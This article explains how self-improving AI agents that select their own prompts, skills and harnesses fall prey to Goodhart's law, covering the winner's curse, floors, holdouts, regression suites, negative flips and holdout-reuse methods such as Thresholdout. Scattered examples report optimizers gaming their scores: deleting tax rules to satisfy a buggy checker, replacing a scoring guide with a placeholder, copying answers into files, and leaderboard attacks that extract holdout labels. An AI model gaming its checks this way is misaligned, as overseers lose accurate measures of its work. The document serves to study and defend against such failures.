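# Holdouts, floors and regression tests as safeguards against Goodhart's law when AI systems select their own procedures

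## How selection by score goes wrong

A self-improving AI agent is a language-model system that revises its own procedure and keeps the revisions that score better on a set of tasks. The procedure may be a prompt, a written skill, a tool, a workflow, a program or a recipe for training another model. The weights of the agent's own model, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same. A model's harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. These systems come up with revisions in very different ways, but Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that each tries a change on a limited number of tasks and adopts it if it scores better than the current version.

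Selecting procedures by score exposes AI systems to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once someone uses it as a target. Over many rounds, the search drifts towards whatever raises the score, including luck and shortcuts. Common safeguards are floors, which set a minimum that no new version may fall below, holdouts, which are tasks kept out of the search, and regression tests, which check that what already worked still does.

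### One round of the loop

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads a file named CLAUDE.md on every turn, so the file's contents act as standing advice. In *EnvOpt* (2026), a second agent runs Claude Code on a collection of broken code repositories, looks for wasted steps and text, and rewrites CLAUDE.md and the rest of Claude Code's environment to remove them.

A coding agent that edits its own instruction file goes through much the same round. The file in use is the incumbent. A proposer, often the same model under a different prompt, reads the file and some recent failures and writes one or more new versions, the candidates. (Hu and Tang's proposer is given the current instruction, a task description and four failures, and writes four rewrites.) The agent then works through a set of tasks under each candidate, and a checker marks each task as passed or failed. A rule called the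 gate compares these marks with the incumbent's. The greedy gate promotes the highest-scoring candidate to incumbent if it beats the current one by any margin. Otherwise the incumbent stays. The next round starts from the surviving file, so the proposer builds on every earlier promotion, including any unsound ones.

The developer cares about population performance, the average score over all tasks of the intended kind, but a benchmark is only a sample of those tasks. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call a promotion false when it brings no real improvement in population performance, which the gate cannot measure directly.

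### Three sets of tasks

In a careful experiment, the proposer learns from a development set, the gate uses a separate selection set to accept or reject changes, and a final test set is used only to report the result. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, let a coding agent learn skills from a stream of about 1,000 tasks in each of four code repositories. They use a fixed panel of 50 other tasks to decide every promotion and another 100 only to measure the outcome. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, divide a much smaller collection, the short programming problems of HumanEval+, into 16 tasks for fitting a predictor of which edits will help, 48 for steering the search and 100 for the report.

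"Holdout" can mean either the selection set or the final test set, and Li and colleagues describe both of theirs as held-out. What matters is which data and scores each part of the system can access. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), the proposer may draw training examples and try drafts on them, but it gets only a single overall score from the validation set, which serves as the selection set. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) is stricter about its final test set. The benchmark scores the accepted agent on the same locked tasks after every round, and none of those results reach the step that writes the next version.

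A holdout that decides promotions can no longer serve as an untouched final test, for two reasons. First, the winner won partly because the holdout tasks suited it, so its score on them is too high even if the proposer never saw a single task. Second, the results can influence later changes to the system. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), an essay on a project to recognise songs in concert recordings, describes a developer who learns from the holdout that the model confuses two songs, adds a rhythmic feature and runs the holdout again. The holdout changed the system even though none of its labels were used in training. The essay defines a holdout as "a promise about unavailable information", which is broken only for the claim that the result helped to shape, so the same recordings can still be used for an unrelated question.

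Published studies do not always keep the tests used for selection separate from those used for evaluation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies searched for better harnesses using unit tests from the same benchmarks on which they reported gains.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

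In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for noise. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal variant, selection leads to cases where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters marks without teaching anything. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, who knows which measure the first party uses and acts to influence that measure.

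For improvement loops, the variants are more usefully grouped into two. One is selection on noise, which is the regressional variant. The other is exploitation of a gap between the measure and the goal, which covers the rest. Using more tasks reduces the noise but does not narrow the gap.

Not everyone counts noise as a case of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, treats the regressional variant as ordinary selection error and beside the point of the law, since Goodhart's name suggests things going wrong unexpectedly. *On Goodhart's law* gives this objection some mathematical support. It analyses the same simple model, M = G plus an error, and finds only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, so that very large errors are comparatively common, the effect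 can become strong, and a higher M then goes with a lower G among the top scorers. An average over a few hundred pass-or-fail tasks has a roughly normal error, so sampling noise should mostly make a gate overrate its choices. A gate that picks the very worst candidate probably has some other problem. Overrating is still harmful when most candidates are bad, as they often are.

### Eight equal candidates

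Suppose a proposer writes eight candidates, each of which would solve 60% of all tasks of the intended kind. The developer scores each one independently on 200 tasks. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance deviation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate appears to score about 65% but falls back to 60% on fresh tasks.

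Now suppose the incumbent is a ninth version with the same true rate, scored in the same way. Each of the nine is equally likely to score highest, so, ignoring ties, a greedy gate replaces the incumbent in eight rounds out of nine, for no gain. The best candidate's average lead over the incumbent is about 5 points on the selection tasks and zero on fresh ones. The difference between those two leads is the optimism gap.

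Testing each candidate on more tasks reduces the overestimate slowly. With 800 tasks per candidate, the standard error halves and the best of the eight appears to score about 62.5%. Adding candidates increases the overestimate, also slowly. The factor is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

Hu and Tang's model also covers the more realistic case where candidates' true rates differ. Let s be the spread of those rates and e the error of each candidate's score. On average, only the fraction s² / (s² + e²) of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. If the eight candidates' true rates vary by 2 points around 60%, with the same error of about 3.5 points, that fraction is about a quarter. The winner is still the best bet among the eight, but on average it scores about 65.7% and has a true rate of about 61.4%. Statisticians call this effect regression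 to the mean or, when someone is picking a winner, the winner's curse.

The model is simplified. In practice, all candidates face the same tasks and are rewrites of one text, so they share part of their error, and that part doesn't affect how the gate ranks them. The curse still occurs. When Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and select on 16 tasks, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

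### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues present REUSE, a gate designed to control three statistical sources of false promotion. One of these is picking the best of several candidates within a round.

Selection errors also accumulate over many rounds of testing. A gate that wrongly passes a worthless candidate only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least one over 20 rounds of worthless candidates. A greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, has no such limit on its errors. Suppose each round brings one candidate that is 3.5 points worse than the incumbent, and the comparison has a standard error of 3.5 points. The candidate wins by luck in about 16% of rounds, and when it wins it appears on average to be nearly 2 points better. The log then shows improvements while the agent gets worse. This risk is realistic because Hu and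 Tang found that after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the incumbent.

Both of these errors would occur even if the developer drew fresh tasks for every round. The remaining source of error is adaptive reuse, which means testing new candidates on tasks whose earlier results helped shape those candidates. An ordinary significance test assumes that the candidate was developed independently of the tasks. In a loop with a fixed selection set, round 30's candidate results from 29 earlier decisions based on the same tasks, and each decision gave the proposer a little information about them. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix this, because the candidates themselves depend on the sample.

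But reusing tasks may also make a greedy gate more cautious than it looks. An incumbent that won by luck keeps its inflated score as long as the tasks stay the same, and later candidates have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It could also keep a lucky incumbent in place.

A loop can make many false promotions and still improve, provided the real gains are large compared with the noise. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents tuned a classifier for 200 rounds. A gate that picked the best of up to eight candidates on 2,000 reused examples made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all its promotions. The final systems were still about 7 points better than the starting one on data the search had not used.

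### A measure that rewards the wrong thing

A larger sample does not correct a biased measure. A candidate's score can be written as its true worth plus a bias plus noise. As the number of tasks grows, the noise goes to zero but the bias does not change, so a gate that picks the highest score reliably picks the candidate with the highest sum of worth and bias. Testing on untouched tasks does not remove the bias either. In the song-recognition project, a rule that used a ninety-second criterion to identify improvised passages labelled several minutes of composed music a jam, and it would have done the same on a perfectly isolated holdout.

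Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built a self-improving system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, argue that an agent can get only as good as the test that scores it, because the test defines what counts as progress. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent whose loop recorded, among other lessons, that a faster optimiser on a proxy is progress only if the proxy tracks the real score.

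The gap between score and quality can arise without any intent to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score other models' answers, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. The study did not cover deliberate manipulation because its models were judged too weak for it. By 2026 researchers were testing for it directly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. The agents' public test data include the correct answers, which their instructions forbid them to use except through the official evaluator.

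### Floors, holdouts and regression tests

A floor is a minimum value on some measure that a candidate must meet, however much it improves elsewhere. It is meant to stop a search from raising the score by sacrificing something the score leaves out. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents look for faster ways to train an image classifier, and the evaluator rejects any trial that falls below a set accuracy. Without that rule, the fastest recipe would hardly train the classifier at all. A floor can also protect the main score from slow decline. *RRSI* (2026) sets one a small tolerance below a reference score, so that a run of small losses cannot add up.

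A holdout is a set of tasks hidden from the proposer. When used for selection, it is meant to reject candidates that merely fit the development tasks, such as an instruction file containing the fix for one particular bug. When used as a final test, it is meant to keep the developer from reporting a winner's lucky score as its true performance. Both uses require held-out tasks that are truly separate from the development tasks. In the song project's first split, no pair of performances appeared on both sides, but a single performance could appear in both a training pair and a held-out pair. A coding agent's holdout would presumably leak in the same way if two bug reports about the same faulty function were on opposite sides of the split.

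A regression test checks that a candidate can still do what the incumbent could do. It is meant to stop losses that an average hides. Say the incumbent solves 120 of 200 tasks, and a candidate solves 15 new ones but breaks 12 old ones. The score rises from 60% to 61.5% and a greedy gate promotes the candidate, although a tenth of what used to work has stopped working. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that edits accepted by gates that use only the average broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the items the agent had already solved, across five benchmarks and four models. Software tests can do the same job for an agent's own code, within limits. In *Small but Mighty* (2026), a purpose-made test suite rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed a module's behaviour, while the repository's existing tests rejected 25.3%.

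A regression in this sense is a loss of ability, whereas regression to the mean is a fall in score with no change in ability, as when the best of the eight candidates drops from 65% to 60% on fresh tasks. The two can look the same in a log. An incumbent that solves a certain task in six attempts out of ten will fail it in the other four with the same instructions. If a developer builds a regression suite from tasks that the incumbent passed once, some of those passes were luck, and even an exact copy of the incumbent will "break" a few of them. The developer can find out how many by running the incumbent again. *Trace Evolution Bench* does this for the overall score. It also scores an agent that never changes four times and treats the gap between the highest and lowest scores as noise.

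## How floors and regression tests work

A gate with floors compares the candidate with the incumbent on several measures. One is the target, the score that the developer wants to raise. The others are guarded measures, which only have to stay high enough. Write b for the incumbent, c for the candidate and j for any one of the guarded measures. The gate promotes c only if

T(c) > T(b), and s_j(c) ≥ max(f_j, s_j(b) − d_j) for every j.

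T is the score on the target, and s_j is the score on guarded measure j, where higher is better. Each guarded measure has two floors, and the higher one applies. The absolute floor, f_j, does not depend on the incumbent. The relative floor, s_j(b) − d_j, is the score of the incumbent, b, minus the slack, d_j.

Suppose a developer measures the share of runs in which a coding agent leaves unrelated files alone, and sets an absolute floor of 90% and a relative floor with 2 points of slack below the incumbent's score. If the incumbent scores 97%, a candidate needs at least 95%. If the incumbent scores 91%, the relative floor is 89%, so the absolute floor applies and the candidate needs 90%. If the incumbent scores 85%, every candidate must reach 90% in one step, and the gate rejects a candidate at 88% even though it improves on the incumbent.

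### Floors against weighted averages

If the developer combines all the measures into one score instead of using floors, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. Say the agent fixes 60% of bug reports and leaves unrelated files alone in 98% of runs, and the developer weights these at 0.7 and 0.3. The combined score is 71.4. A candidate that fixes 72% of bugs but leaves unrelated files alone in only 80% of runs gets 74.4 and wins. The floors above would reject it, because they require 96% on the second measure. A heavier weight on the second measure would also stop this candidate, but a larger gain in bug fixing could still offset the same loss. A floor allows a small loss without penalty and rejects any candidate with a larger one, however many more bugs it fixes.

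A limit this strict can block worthwhile changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, use nearly the same rule for updates to diagnostic software. No measure may fall by more than a set margin, and at least one must improve. For a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans, the measures would be the share of real blockages it finds and the share of clear scans it correctly labels as clear. In one of their examples, the rule rejects a model that probably offers a better trade-off between the two measures than the current one, because one measure falls by slightly more than the margin.

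*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that rewrite their own prompts, skills, tools and code. A candidate must do at least as well as the incumbent on the current batch of 40 training tasks, and may lose at most 2.5 points (one task) on each of the two previous batches. There is no absolute floor. The full system raised accuracy on questions about telecom networks from 43.4% to 86.9%, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it without this rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

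### Building a regression suite

A regression suite usually draws its cases from past successes and past failures. Past successes are tasks that the incumbent already solves, and they protect abilities that nobody is currently working on. Past failures are tasks that an earlier version got wrong and a later edit fixed. Programmers often add a test for each bug they fix so that it can't come back unnoticed, and the same habit works for an agent's instruction file.

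Running the incumbent five times on each task before pinning it as a case screens out most lucky passes. A task that the agent solves 60% of the time has only about an 8% chance of passing all five runs.

The gate can then check either the suite's average or each case. The average is easier to keep steady. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of loops that rewrote prompts, mostly for contract review, and kept an edit only if the pass rate on the training cases did not fall. Over roughly fifty iterations, the system's fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 edits. Six of the 13 had lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. Checking the average easily detects a drop that large, but it cannot detect an edit that breaks five cases and fixes five others.

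A per-case check catches such swaps, but it is much more sensitive to chance. If a suite has 50 cases and the agent passes each one 99% of the time, an unchanged agent passes all 50 in only 61% of runs. The developer can rerun the failed cases or allow a few failures.

### Negative flips

A per-case check finds cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, calls these negative flips and the reverse positive flips. The change in accuracy is the share of cases that are positive flips minus the share that are negative flips.

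*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips between successive releases of open language models. Llama 3.1 solved ten more of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval than Llama 3 did, a gain of 6.1 points. It also failed 17 of the 86 problems that Llama 3 had solved, so it must have solved 27 that Llama 3 had failed. On a set of harder maths problems, a new version of Mistral gained 1.8 points overall but failed 55% of the problems its predecessor had solved.

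Researchers calculate flip rates with different denominators, so published figures need to be compared with care. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides the negative flips by all test cases, which gives about 10% for the Llama update on HumanEval. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right and report 19.8%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out that the rate over all test cases cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which makes strong and weak models hard to compare. It therefore also divides the flips by the new model's errors. By that measure, the old model had solved about a quarter of the problems Llama 3.1 got wrong.

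The promotion rule can limit negative flips by guarding one more measure, the share of the incumbent's successes that the candidate keeps. The incumbent scores 100% by definition, so the slack is the largest share of flips the gate allows. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues applied the limit during training. They required a flip rate of zero, or below a constant, and then relaxed this into an extra term in the training objective, which brings back a weighted trade-off. A gate can avoid this relaxation because it only compares finished candidates.

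A regression suite for a coding agent needs some tasks on which the incumbent model is highly confident. Testing only low-confidence cases requires fewer tests and works fairly well for multiple-choice questions. On HumanEval, however, Sheng and Lu found that the incumbent's confidence was, on average, hardly better than chance at predicting which solutions would break. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also notes that updated image classifiers can fail on cases that the old model classified correctly with high confidence.

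Sheng and Lu had each model always choose its most probable next token, so a second run would give the same results. Agents usually choose tokens with some randomness, so some of their flips will be noise.

A developer can also keep both versions of a model and send the risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, sending 10% of the cases to the old model. Accuracy clearly improved for only one update, by 1.8 points, because the old model also fails cases that the new one would have solved.

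### Floors on true performance

A floor on a measured score can let through a candidate whose true performance is below the floor. If the floor is 90% on a test of 200 tasks, a candidate whose true rate is 88% will pass over a fifth of the time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn rewards, dealt with this by putting the floor on true performance and limiting the chance of falling below it.

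Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, start from records of past decisions and look for a better policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The user picks a lower bound ρ− and a risk δ. If π is the policy that the algorithm returns and ρ(π) is its true performance, the algorithm guarantees that

Pr(ρ(π) < ρ−) ≤ δ.

The safety test behind such a guarantee needs two separate sets of data, because testing a candidate on the data used to select it would inflate its score, an effect called the winner's curse. The algorithm uses the first set to find a promising candidate policy. It uses the second to compute a lower confidence bound, a value that the candidate's true performance exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm returns the candidate if this bound is above the floor. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution, and the old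 policy stays. In a set of slides called *safe reinforcement learning*, the search gets 20% of the data and the test gets 80%, and the floor is the current policy's performance.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to many kinds of unwanted behaviour. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user describes each unwanted behaviour i by a function g_i that is positive when there is too much of it. If D is the data and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

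Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i.

An absolute floor is the special case g_j = f_j − s_j, where s_j now means the true score. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Thomas works, a Seldonian algorithm avoided several kinds of gender bias when predicting the grades of about 43,000 students in Brazil.

This kind of floor rejects many good candidates when data are scarce. With 200 tasks, a candidate must solve 188 of them, or 94%, before the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 90%. With 50 tasks, it must solve 49. A candidate with a true rate of 93% would pass the 200-task test only about a third of the time. The guarantee also fails under adaptive reuse, when a loop uses the same suite in every round.

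### Slack accumulates

A relative floor drops whenever a newly promoted procedure has a lower guarded score than the incumbent it replaces. Suppose each new procedure may score up to 5% below the incumbent, and ten promotions in a row use all of that slack. The guarded score falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its starting value. An ability that began at 90% ends at about 54%, even though every promotion obeyed the rule and raised the target score. An absolute floor would have kept the ability at or above 80% if it had been set there.

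Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be shown to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng and colleagues simulated it for a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people it labels correctly) both started at about 0.79. The margin for "not much worse" was 0.05. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. A gate that compared each update with the latest approved version let both measures fall to about 0.72 over roughly nine updates. When the gate always compared updates with the original version, the measures ended at 0.78.

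Anchoring the floor to the original version gives little protection to later gains. In another simulation, the classifier started at about 0.70, and the proposed updates first improved, then alternately worsened and improved. The gate anchored to the original accepted many of the declines, and the classifier ended at 0.749, compared with 0.801 under the gate anchored to the latest version.

Anchoring to the best version so far would protect those gains, but the best measured score is partly due to luck. If a developer scores one unchanged agent ten times with a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 5 points too high on average. A gate that used this score as its anchor and allowed less than 5 points of slack would reject most candidates that are just as good as the agent. Scoring the best version again on fresh tasks removes the excess, but the developer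 has to find and pay for those tasks.

Feng and colleagues prefer to test each candidate against every previously approved version, from the oldest to the newest, stopping at the first failure. This order keeps the error rate of the whole series down to that of a single test. A candidate that should be rejected can get through only if it passes the test against the first version it should have failed against, and the chance of that is already limited. In the two simulations, this gate ended at 0.78 and 0.80, close to the better of the simple gates each time.

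This gate slows progress. When every proposed update was a real improvement of 4 points, average specificity over the run was 0.753 under this gate, 0.770 under the gate that used only the latest version, and 0.790 when every update was accepted. An agent's developer would also have to store old results or keep old versions running. Feng and colleagues conclude that none of their automatic policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement, and suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years.

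Jiang and colleagues do measure slack from the latest version, but after each pass through the training tasks, their system scores all the accepted versions on a separate validation set and continues from the best one. This limits any decline in the average score, though one skill could still get worse while the others improve.

### Many floors reject harmless candidates

The other drawback is that adding floors raises the chance of rejecting a harmless candidate. If each of twenty independent checks has a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless candidate, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real checks tend to overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. If all twenty always rejected the same candidates, it would be 5%.

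Even a 5% false alarm rate requires some slack. Without it, a candidate as good as the incumbent scores lower on each measure almost half the time, and three independent checks would reject it in nearly seven rounds out of eight.

Paired tests, which run both versions on the same tasks, reduce the noise in the comparison. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each solve 80% of tasks. If each faces its own set of 100, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. If they face the same 100 tasks and get different results on ten of them, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, about the same reduction as tripling the number of tasks. The developer needs both versions' results on the same tasks, either stored or from new runs. The benefit shrinks if two runs of the same version often disagree.

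With a standard error of 3.2 points, a slack of about 5 points gives one check a false alarm rate of 5%. To keep the combined rate of twenty such checks at 5%, the developer would have to widen the slack to about 9 points. The checks would then usually miss a real loss of 5 points in one skill.

Merging the twenty suites into one of 2,000 tasks reduces the necessary slack to about 1.2 points. But if the agent gets 20 points worse at one of the twenty skills, the merged score drops by only one point, and the agent will still pass the gate more often than not. A reasonable compromise is to set separate floors for the few skills whose loss would be serious and pool the rest.

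Slack is almost meaningless in very small suites. Most of Wahi's suites had fewer than twenty cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case. In a suite of 17, one case is worth about 6 points, so a gate with a slack of 5 points would reject a candidate for a single unlucky failure.

### What floors and regression tests miss

Floors and regression tests protect only what someone chose to measure. For example, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) separates regressions in accuracy from regressions in robustness, a model's resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. A regression suite of ordinary inputs would find only the regressions in accuracy.

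Wahi describes such a gap in an early prototype, where one model rated code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote its instructions. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then produced text that the surrounding program could not read, so the program silently filled in a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate promoted the broken prompt. A floor on the share of readable answers would have blocked it. Before scoring anything, Wahi's later system checks that an edited prompt still loads and still specifies the same output format.

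The measures that floors and regression tests protect can also be wrong. A bug in Wahi's import program marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the checker counted this as an error, and the optimizer removed the error by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. If the developer had added that case to a regression suite, the suite would have blocked any later edit that restored the rules.

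A proposer that can see the regression suite can fit its edits to the cases in it, and even indirect access carries some of this risk. When an edit lowers the pass rate in Wahi's system, a separate model diagnoses the cases that broke, and the optimizer uses the diagnosis to try again, up to three times. This helps the optimizer make real repairs, but a detailed diagnosis could also let it write the answers to those cases into the prompt. Repeated regression tests would then favour edits that pass the listed cases without keeping the ability those cases are meant to test.

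Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. They use a second gate to reject edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the agent's files or add more than five examples. When they removed this gate, accuracy on the final test set fell from 86.9% to 80.1%, even though every accepted edit still had to pass the check on recent batches. They tested this on only one benchmark.

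Hiding the regression tests makes overfitting to them harder. *Self-Harness* (2026), a loop in which a model improves its own harness, runs its regression tests on held-out tasks and accepts only edits that bring a gain without unacceptable regressions. But if the model receives only the verdict, it gets no information about what its edit broke, which makes repairs harder. Each verdict also reveals a little about the hidden tasks.

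## The mathematics of reusing a holdout

A proposer that sees only its scores on a hidden test can still work out many of the answers. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were decided by coin flips, so no method can predict them better than chance. The proposer submits 1,000 random answer sheets, reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. This combined sheet scores about 60%. If each sheet came from a random rule that could also answer new questions, a majority vote of those rules, with the same reversals, would still get only 50% of new questions right.

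A random sheet's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or half a percentage point. After the reversals, every sheet scores at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. This means an average of about 504 of the 1,000 sheets are right on each question. That count has a standard deviation of about 16 across questions, so the majority vote is right on about 60% of them.

With k submissions and n questions, the average advantage of one sheet is proportional to 1/√n, and pooling k independent votes increases it in proportion to √k. The inflation is therefore about 0.32 × √(k/n), as long as k is much smaller than n. Picking the best single sheet inflates the score far less. The best of 1,000 random sheets scores about 51.6%, and adding more sheets raises that score very slowly.

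*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. It would reach about 57% here, because only half the sheets are used in the vote. Rounding the published scores protects against the attack only if the rounding is coarse. The attack works with scores accurate to within 1/√n, which is one percentage point in this example. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes a related attack that achieved a perfect score in the first stage of a Kaggle competition on cervical cancer screening.

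A developer could make the same mistake honestly. Suppose the developer tries hundreds of small wording changes and combines those that slightly raised the selection score into one prompt. The combined prompt may do well on the selection set even if none of the changes helps on other tasks. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a scientist combines many weak correlations into one strong but false finding. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied over a hundred Kaggle competitions to see how often this happens in practice.

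### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) began the mathematical study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They asked how many questions a developer can answer correctly from a sample of size n when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the developer reports exact averages, the number grows only in proportion to n. Adding random noise to every answer raises it to about n². The noise makes each answer slightly less accurate but hides the small chance deviations that the majority vote exploits.

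Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) present in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gives out information from the holdout only when it has to. It needs a training set that the proposer can see, such as an agent's development set, and a holdout that the proposer can't see. The developer chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each candidate, the method then takes these steps:

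1. If the budget has run out, stop answering.
2. Compute the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add random noise to the threshold, and check whether the two scores differ by more than the noisy threshold.
4. If they do not, return the training score and leave the budget unchanged.
5. If they do, return the holdout score with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.

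With a threshold of 4 points, if a candidate scores 70% on the training set and 68% on the holdout, the answer will usually be 70%. The proposer learns only that the two scores are close. If a candidate scores 80% and 66%, the answer will be near 66%, and the query uses one unit of budget.

The guarantee rests on differential privacy, a property that computer scientists devised to protect individual records in a database. An answer has this property if replacing any one case in the holdout would hardly change its probability. Anything the proposer writes from such answers has it too. A candidate therefore can't be closely fitted to the particular cases in the holdout, because the proposer would probably have written much the same candidate if some of those cases had been different.

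The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and at most in proportion to the budget, but the constants are very large. To score 100 candidates to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires a holdout of about 14 million cases. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and chose looser ones for their own experiment.

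That experiment used a training set and a holdout of 10,000 cases each. Every case had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The classifier then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations. With an ordinary holdout, its measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

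The ordinary holdout failed because the analyst used it twice, first to approve attributes and then to score the classifier built from them. About 5% of the worthless attributes, or roughly 500, pass both checks by luck. Their correlation with the holdout labels averages only about 0.015, but a classifier that combines all 500 votes gets 63% of those labels right.

When the analyst used the holdout through Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, essentially no overfitting to the holdout occurred, and the reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly predictive, enough for an ideal classifier to reach about 61% accuracy, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

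An agent that improves itself could use up the budget quickly. If its proposer writes fixes for particular development tasks into the instruction file, the resulting candidate will score much higher on those tasks than on the holdout, and each such candidate uses one unit of the budget.

### Counting possible histories

A simpler argument covers any kind of feedback and needs no noise. It starts from a candidate that the developer fixes before drawing the n holdout tasks. If each task gives a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average:

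Pr(|measured score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Now let the proposer write its final candidate after receiving feedback from the holdout, and suppose this feedback can take at most M different forms. For each form, there is one candidate that the proposer would write. (If it makes random choices, the argument applies to each possible sequence of choices separately.) So there is a list of at most M possible final candidates, and the list does not depend on which tasks the holdout happens to contain. The chance that at least one candidate on the list has a misleading score is at most M times the chance for a single candidate, or 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final candidate's measured score differs from its true score by at most

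ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

Dwork and colleagues call this the description-length approach, because log₂ M bits are enough to describe which form the feedback took. Sun and colleagues count decision histories similarly in their REUSE gate.

Take a selection set of 1,000 tasks, 20 rounds of feedback, and a δ of 5%. The bound depends heavily on what the proposer sees in each round:

| Feedback to the proposer | Possible histories (M) | Maximum error, in points |
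|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.3 |
| Accept or reject, with at most three acceptances | 1,351 | 7.4 |
| Accept or reject, with no limit on acceptances | 1,048,576 | 9.4 |
| Exact score | about 10⁶⁰ | 26.6 |

An accept-or-reject verdict reveals one bit, while an exact score out of 1,000 reveals about ten. To keep the maximum error below 10 points, the developer can release about 23 bits in total. That allows about 23 verdicts but only two exact scores, so the holdout can be reused more times when each test gives less feedback.

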